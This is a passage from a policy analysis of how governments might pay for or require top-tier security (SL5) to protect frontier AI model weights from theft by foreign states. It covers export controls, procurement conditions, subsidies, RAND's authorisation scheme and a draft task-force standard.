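BIS enforces these rules mainly through the companies that sell and operate the chips. These companies must investigate their customers, including who owns them. BIS can put an offending company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology, and can threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. In 2025 CEPA described the agency as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, which is a problem as the number of data centres grows.

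Export controls are a poor defence against theft because they only regulate whom a company may supply. They help only when the government makes good security a condition of the sale and checks that it is in place. A July 2025 executive order on exporting American AI does something like this. Companies that want federal support for a complete package of chips, models and applications must include measures to secure the models. The order sets no level of security, so basic measures could qualify.

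CNAS recommends a firmer version, in which the US would make basic AI security a condition of approving AI infrastructure and of access to its technology. The Gulf deals suggest that buyers would accept demanding conditions. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, owned mostly by American investors. G42's licence-free access to chips lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. A state willing to give up control of its leading AI company to get chips would probably also agree to guard weights properly if the US insisted.

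### When the buyer owns the loss

A state is more likely to pay to protect weights if the model is its own. If China copied OpenAI's weights from Abu Dhabi, the UAE would lose as little as the bank in the earlier example, though it might worry that Washington would stop sending chips. But if a state trained a frontier model for its own armed forces and kept it secret, a rival with a copy could learn what the model can do, test attacks on it and use it against its owner. That state would have a selfish reason to pay, as an air force does with a secret radar.

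Such a state could also protect its weights more easily than a commercial developer, because a model that serves a few thousand officials can stay on an isolated network, and those officials can wait an hour for an answer. Even so, a small state might not find SL5 worthwhile at $2 billion a year, the figure in the earlier example. South Korea's whole model project received about a fifth of that.

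States that have trained their own models have generally published them. Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model trained on a public supercomputer, in September 2025, and an Abu Dhabi government institute has published its Falcon models since 2023. These developers want other people to use the models, and have no need to protect public weights from theft.

France's armed forces come closest to behaving like an owner. In 2025 their ministry opened a classified AI supercomputer that has no internet connection and is maintained only by French citizens with security clearance. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Mistral for models that would run on infrastructure under French control. But a month earlier Mistral had published the weights of its largest new model, Mistral Large 3. The ministry therefore has good reason to protect its own files, and any version of a model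 trained on them, but not the weights that Mistral publishes.

No government outside the United States is publicly known to have required a developer to protect its shared weights against a top state, though a military might well keep such a requirement secret. The published programmes, which account for most of the known spending, give developers little reason to expect one.

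## What would it take for government money to produce SL5 at a frontier developer?

According to *AI Security Priorities*, developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. A government that wanted SL5 would therefore have to pay for it long before it existed and persuade companies that earn very little from government work to accept it.

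*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government should treat the security of American frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for each company. The result would then depend largely on how the government spends the money, because the easiest thing for it to buy is protection for its own copy of a model.

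### An enclave or the whole company

In this illustrative example, a government wants SL5 from a developer that earns $1 billion a year from government customers and keeps half of that as margin. A secure enclave for the government's copy of the model would cost $100 million a year. Bringing the whole company to SL5 would cost $2 billion a year, as in the earlier example.

If the government accepts an enclave, the developer builds one and keeps $400 million. If the government instead requires SL5 across the company, the developer earns $500 million in margin, spends $2 billion and loses $1.5 billion a year, so it does better by dropping the customer.

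| Yearly government revenue | Margin | Profit with an enclave | Profit with company-wide SL5 | Developer's choice if the government refuses an enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $400 million | −$1.5 billion | Drops the customer |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $1.9 billion | Zero | Breaks even |
| $6 billion | $3 billion | $2.9 billion | $1 billion | Builds SL5 |

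Company-wide SL5 pays for itself when government revenue reaches $4 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.5), or 8 per cent of this developer's $50 billion in sales. The government's actual share of a frontier developer's revenue is probably below 2 per cent.

The $4 billion leaves out what may be the larger cost, slower research. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, expects SL5 to be very costly mainly because it would slow development, but bases this on conversations with security people, not measurements. If slower research reduced the developer's commercial sales by $2 billion a year, the developer would lose another $1 billion in margin, and the government would have to spend $6 billion a year for SL5 to break even.

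In every row of the table, the developer earns $1.9 billion more with an enclave than with company-wide SL5. So if officials accept enclaves, spending more on AI doesn't give the developer a reason to choose company-wide SL5. If a government bought $6 billion of services a year on those terms, the developer would be very profitable, but its main systems would get no extra protection.

### Six ways to pay

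The table lists six ways to pay for security, with their costs in this example.

| Route | What the developer gets | Cost to the government | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement condition | Permission to sell to agencies | Nothing extra | The developer leaves if sales are below $4 billion |
| Higher price | A premium for coming from a secured company | $1.5 billion a year | Agencies pay 2.5 times as much for the same answers |
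| Repayment of costs | A refund of its security spending | $40 million a year under normal cost-sharing, up to $2 billion for a full refund | Little reason to keep costs down |
| Research funding | Cheaper security technology | Depends on the programme | Nobody has to use the results |
| Government-built site | Space in a highly secure data centre | Tens of billions of dollars in total | Protects only what is inside |
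| Payment in kind | Staff vetting, threat reports, simulated attacks | Mostly officials' time | Few qualified people, and developers can decline |

A procurement condition appeals to officials because it needs no budget. The developer pays the whole cost, so the condition works only if the developer badly wants the business.

If the developer raised its price to cover the $1.5 billion loss, agencies would have to pay $2.5 billion for services that now cost them $1 billion. An official would find that hard to defend if a less secure rival offered an equally good model at the old price.

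Under the overhead rules described earlier, agencies that supply 2 per cent of the developer's revenue would refund only about $40 million. Congress would probably have to create a separate programme to refund the rest, and officials would have to check that the company was not charging the programme for guards it would have hired anyway.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests two variations, one of which is a tax incentive. A credit worth a quarter of the SL5 bill would cut the developer's cost to $1.5 billion and lower the government revenue needed to break even to $3 billion. But the credit would reward spending on security whether or not it stops attackers.

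The government could also promise to buy from any developer that reaches a verified security level. Taxpayers would then pay only if a developer succeeds, which is a big advantage when experts disagree about whether SL5 is possible. But the developer has to fund the work until then and loses that money if the work fails, whereas with a research grant the government takes that risk.

Government help in kind is cheap, and some of it can't be bought elsewhere. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), suggests that government hackers could test developers' defences, as they already do for defence contractors at no charge. Some of these teams can use classified reports on how foreign agencies operate. Government teams can also take longer. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months simulating an attack on one federal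 agency, while private testers typically take two to three months. But the teams are short of staff, and CISA's lost people to budget cuts in early 2025.

Ordinary employment vetting covers little beyond criminal records and past jobs, whereas a clearance investigation looks at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel. *AI Security Priorities* describes a middle option in which the government checks a researcher for links to foreign intelligence without granting a formal clearance. That might suit the many foreign researchers who could not get a clearance.

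The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth for importance but did not put them in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, presumably because buildings and research are expensive. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from these recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked outside reviewers to check for bias.

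### RAND's authorisation for federal use

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. They then compared four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
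| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Of the options, only authorisation for federal use relies on government buying. It would extend FedRAMP, the scheme for cloud services, to AI developers, and the White House could start it with a policy memo instead of a new law. A programme office would decide which security tier a model needed. As with cloud services, an outside assessor would then check the developer, and agencies could rely on the result. An authorisation might last two years, and the office could suspend or withdraw it if the developer failed to fix a problem.

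The proposed tiers use RAND's scale. A model that handles personnel files would need SL1 to SL3, one that handles law enforcement data would need SL4, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. The scheme would also cover how developers protect models during development, which current cloud service approvals do not.

This is a rare proposal that would make SL5 a condition of a purchase. Mitch and colleagues still rate it medium because a developer can refuse to take part or seek only a lower tier. Companies would also bear the costs themselves. The developer in the example would decline the top tier and keep selling to agencies that handle less sensitive data.

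The tiers are also wrong for this purpose because they reflect how sensitive an agency's data is and how much harm a compromised model could do to the government's work. If an agency used the world's most capable model only for personnel files, its developer would need no more than SL3, although a foreign state would want the weights just as much. Mitch and colleagues say the scheme is meant to let the government use private AI safely, and they give correcting the market's failure to protect society as a reason for the legal standards instead.

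### Nevo's sprint

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes spending public money on the security itself. Under the plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the White House would coordinate two to three years of work in five areas.

| Area | Main work | Agencies involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Search the code that AI companies rely on for flaws, rewrite insecure parts, and prove that key parts work as intended | NSA, CISA, and DARPA, the defence research agency |
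| Hardware | Share government methods of tamper-proofing with chip makers, fund new designs, and trace suppliers | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department |
| Staff | Screen people with sensitive access, limit what they can reach, and protect them from threats | CISA and the agency that inspects defence contractors |
| Buildings | Study, test and then build SL5 data centres | Defence and energy departments |
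| Joint operations | Simulate attacks every quarter and share intelligence on real ones | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

The simulated attacks would be much harsher than those in a commercial test. Government teams would use unknown software flaws, break into buildings, try to deceive staff, and start some attacks with an employee's login. Developers would have to fix serious problems quickly.

Nevo gives a cost only for the data centres, "tens of billions" of dollars. If that meant $30 billion over ten years, it would be $3 billion a year, more than SL5 costs the developer in the example. But a data centre's cost is mostly chips and power equipment, which developers would have to buy anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much less. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

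The programme would begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. They would serve government customers and could also take in a model found after training to be critical to national security. Moving a model at that stage would give it only limited protection, because its weights would already have spent months on the developer's ordinary research machines, where a state might have copied them.

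Nevo's aim is "optionality", meaning that the country could move quickly to SL5 if it had to. This avoids most of the slowdown in research, since nobody has to work under SL5 rules until they are needed. But even once the technology exists, a developer still has to pay to run it and accept the delays. Nevo leaves open whether the government would require that, reward it or leave the choice to the company.

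### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted for the SL5 Task Force similarly aims to have SL5 ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, also plans to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, according to its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

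Those dates are hard to reconcile with *AI Security Priorities*, which gives a minimum of five years and so points to 2031 or later. Part of the gap may come from the difference between having everything ready for SL5 and running a whole company at SL5. Even so, 2028 looks optimistic for a standard that was still at version 0.1 in March 2026.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. A developer would do its research and training on a network with no outside connections, and keep the weights in even more isolated areas of that network, each within a single building. The draft calls these areas "Weight Enclaves". Unlike the secure enclaves that agencies buy for themselves, they would hold the developer's main copies of the weights.

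Only tested and approved code could run next to the weights, so researchers could not experiment on them interactively. Any transfer above a fixed limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres. Losing that option would cost a developer that had planned to use it far more than the drives.

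AI chips would also need new protections, including resistance to attackers with physical access. Chip makers have to design these in before manufacturing starts, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. The government could help a lot by ordering early, because a chip maker is more likely to add a feature if several large buyers have asked for it. Brundage suggests the government announce that it will consider such features in future contracts, and offer chip companies tax credits to develop them faster.

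Staff vetting is the clearest case where money is not enough. The draft has five levels of checks, with a questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, but a private company can use only the records it can legally access. Thiergart and colleagues call these checks the strongest approximation a private company can manage, and they aren't sure it is enough. Developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

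A small classified contract might therefore be worth more to a developer for the staff vetting than for the revenue. The vetting would be limited, because the government clears only the people who need access to its secrets for that contract.

The draft also leaves a gap in assurance, because the company's own chief security officer approves each site. Under the government's rules for secure rooms, officials do this. A government paying $2 billion a year would surely want to send its own inspectors.

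### Making SL5 cheaper

Brundage argues that companies can all improve their security for much less if they research the problem together and publish what they learn than if each works alone. Some security tools have also become more convenient over time. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services, is safer and easier than a separate password for each.

Besides better chips, Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for free software that shows developers how to let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. Companies' systems differ, so each would have to adapt the software, but they could start from a tested design. Brundage concedes that nobody knows how quickly costs would fall, and thinks research and pilot projects are the way to find out.

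In the example, each dollar that research cuts from the yearly cost of SL5 reduces the government revenue needed to break even by two dollars. If research cut that cost from $2 billion to $500 million, the developer could afford SL5 with its existing $1 billion of government business.

Cheaper tools could also reduce delays, which subsidies can't easily do. Brundage thinks a security measure that slowed a company's research by half would be untenable, and reimbursing the company for guards' wages would not change that. But even at $500 million, SL5 would cost five times as much as the enclave, so the developer would still need a reason to choose SL5.

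### Suppliers that walk away

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict terms could discourage developers from selling to the government, which would leave agencies without the best AI. Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already report that the rules on classified work and the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements keep them out of defence contracting.

The government could respond by applying the strictest terms only to the most capable models and announcing those terms years in advance. It could also let suppliers that reject the terms leave. Suppose four developers each have $1 billion of government business and only one agrees to company-wide SL5. If that developer wins all $4 billion, it breaks even.

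AI Lab Watch predicts in a footnote that a developer that adopted SL5 alone would become less competitive, unless perhaps it became the US government's favoured supplier. So far, the Pentagon has cared more about terms of use and speed than about security when choosing AI companies, so spending $2 billion a year in the hope of such favour would be a big risk.

The plan would also make agencies depend on a single company, which could raise its prices. The other three developers would lose their only reason to improve their security, and a foreign state could steal an equally good model from one of them.

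### Copies outside the enclave

Officials could close the loophole by applying the condition to the model rather than to the place where the agency uses it. The contract would then cover every copy of the weights, the machines that trained them, and later models of equal or greater ability. This wording would be clearer than section 1513, which lawyers can read as covering only the government's own server.

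The Task Force's draft could be a starting point, because it applies to any model that passes a certain level of capability, whoever the customer is. But the draft lets each developer set that level. A government would have to specify the level in the contract, or the developer could decide that none of its models qualified.

A developer could still avoid the condition by training a separate, weaker model for agencies. If that cost $300 million a year, the company would keep $200 million of its margin and leave the security of its best model unchanged. To prevent this, officials would have to insist on the developer's best model and be willing to go without it.

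### A buyer that changes its mind

A developer would have to keep up its security spending through at least one presidential election, and probably several budget disputes. It would have good reason to worry that government policy might change, since US officials have recently suspended part of CMMC and withdrawn export controls on model weights.

Suppose the government promises $6 billion of business a year to a developer that reaches SL5, and the developer expects to make $1 billion a year from the deal. If the government cancels after the developer has committed its $2 billion for the year, the developer loses that money. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of cancellation is below one in three. This calculation leaves out the years of building work that would have to come first.

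A cancellation fee of $2 billion would remove this part of the risk. Long contracts would help too. *AI Security Priorities* cites a RAND study of public-private partnerships in which contracts often ran for more than twenty years. The government can also spend the money on research and buildings. A later administration could stop buying AI from a secured developer, but it could not easily undo published research or a finished building.

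### Buying security or requiring it

Mitch and colleagues sketch a legal regime in which Congress would give a regulator power over every developer of high-risk models, including those that sell nothing to the government. The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the withdrawn export controls. Inspectors would visit developers, government hackers would test their defences, and employees could report problems in confidence.

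A law would also help with competition. AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't easily prove to its rivals how secure it is, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners. A regulator could check them all. The developers could then pass on the cost without losing customers to a less secure American rival. Similarly, the 5,000 customers in the earlier example would have voted for a surcharge that everyone had to pay.

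Mitch and colleagues suggest fines for the worst failures that start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a total of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $1 billion, half the yearly cost of SL5, so a company that thought only about money would pay the fine. The regulator's power to halt the training of new models would probably be a much stronger deterrent.

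Even this regime might not aim at SL5. Mitch and colleagues say its performance standards would generally correspond to SL3 and SL4, and they reserve SL5 for the top tier of the voluntary scheme. That may be realistic, since a law cannot make companies use protections that nobody has built yet.

The government may therefore do best to pay first for the research, chip designs and pilot sites, which no single developer has enough reason to fund. Once SL5 was available, a law could require it for every model above a certain capability, so that no developer could escape the cost by giving up a government contract. In the example, paying for SL5 in full at four developers would cost taxpayers $8 billion a year, whereas a law would leave most of that cost to the companies and their customers. But an American law would not bind developers in other countries, and a state that could no longer steal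 the best American model might steal a slightly weaker one from a foreign developer.
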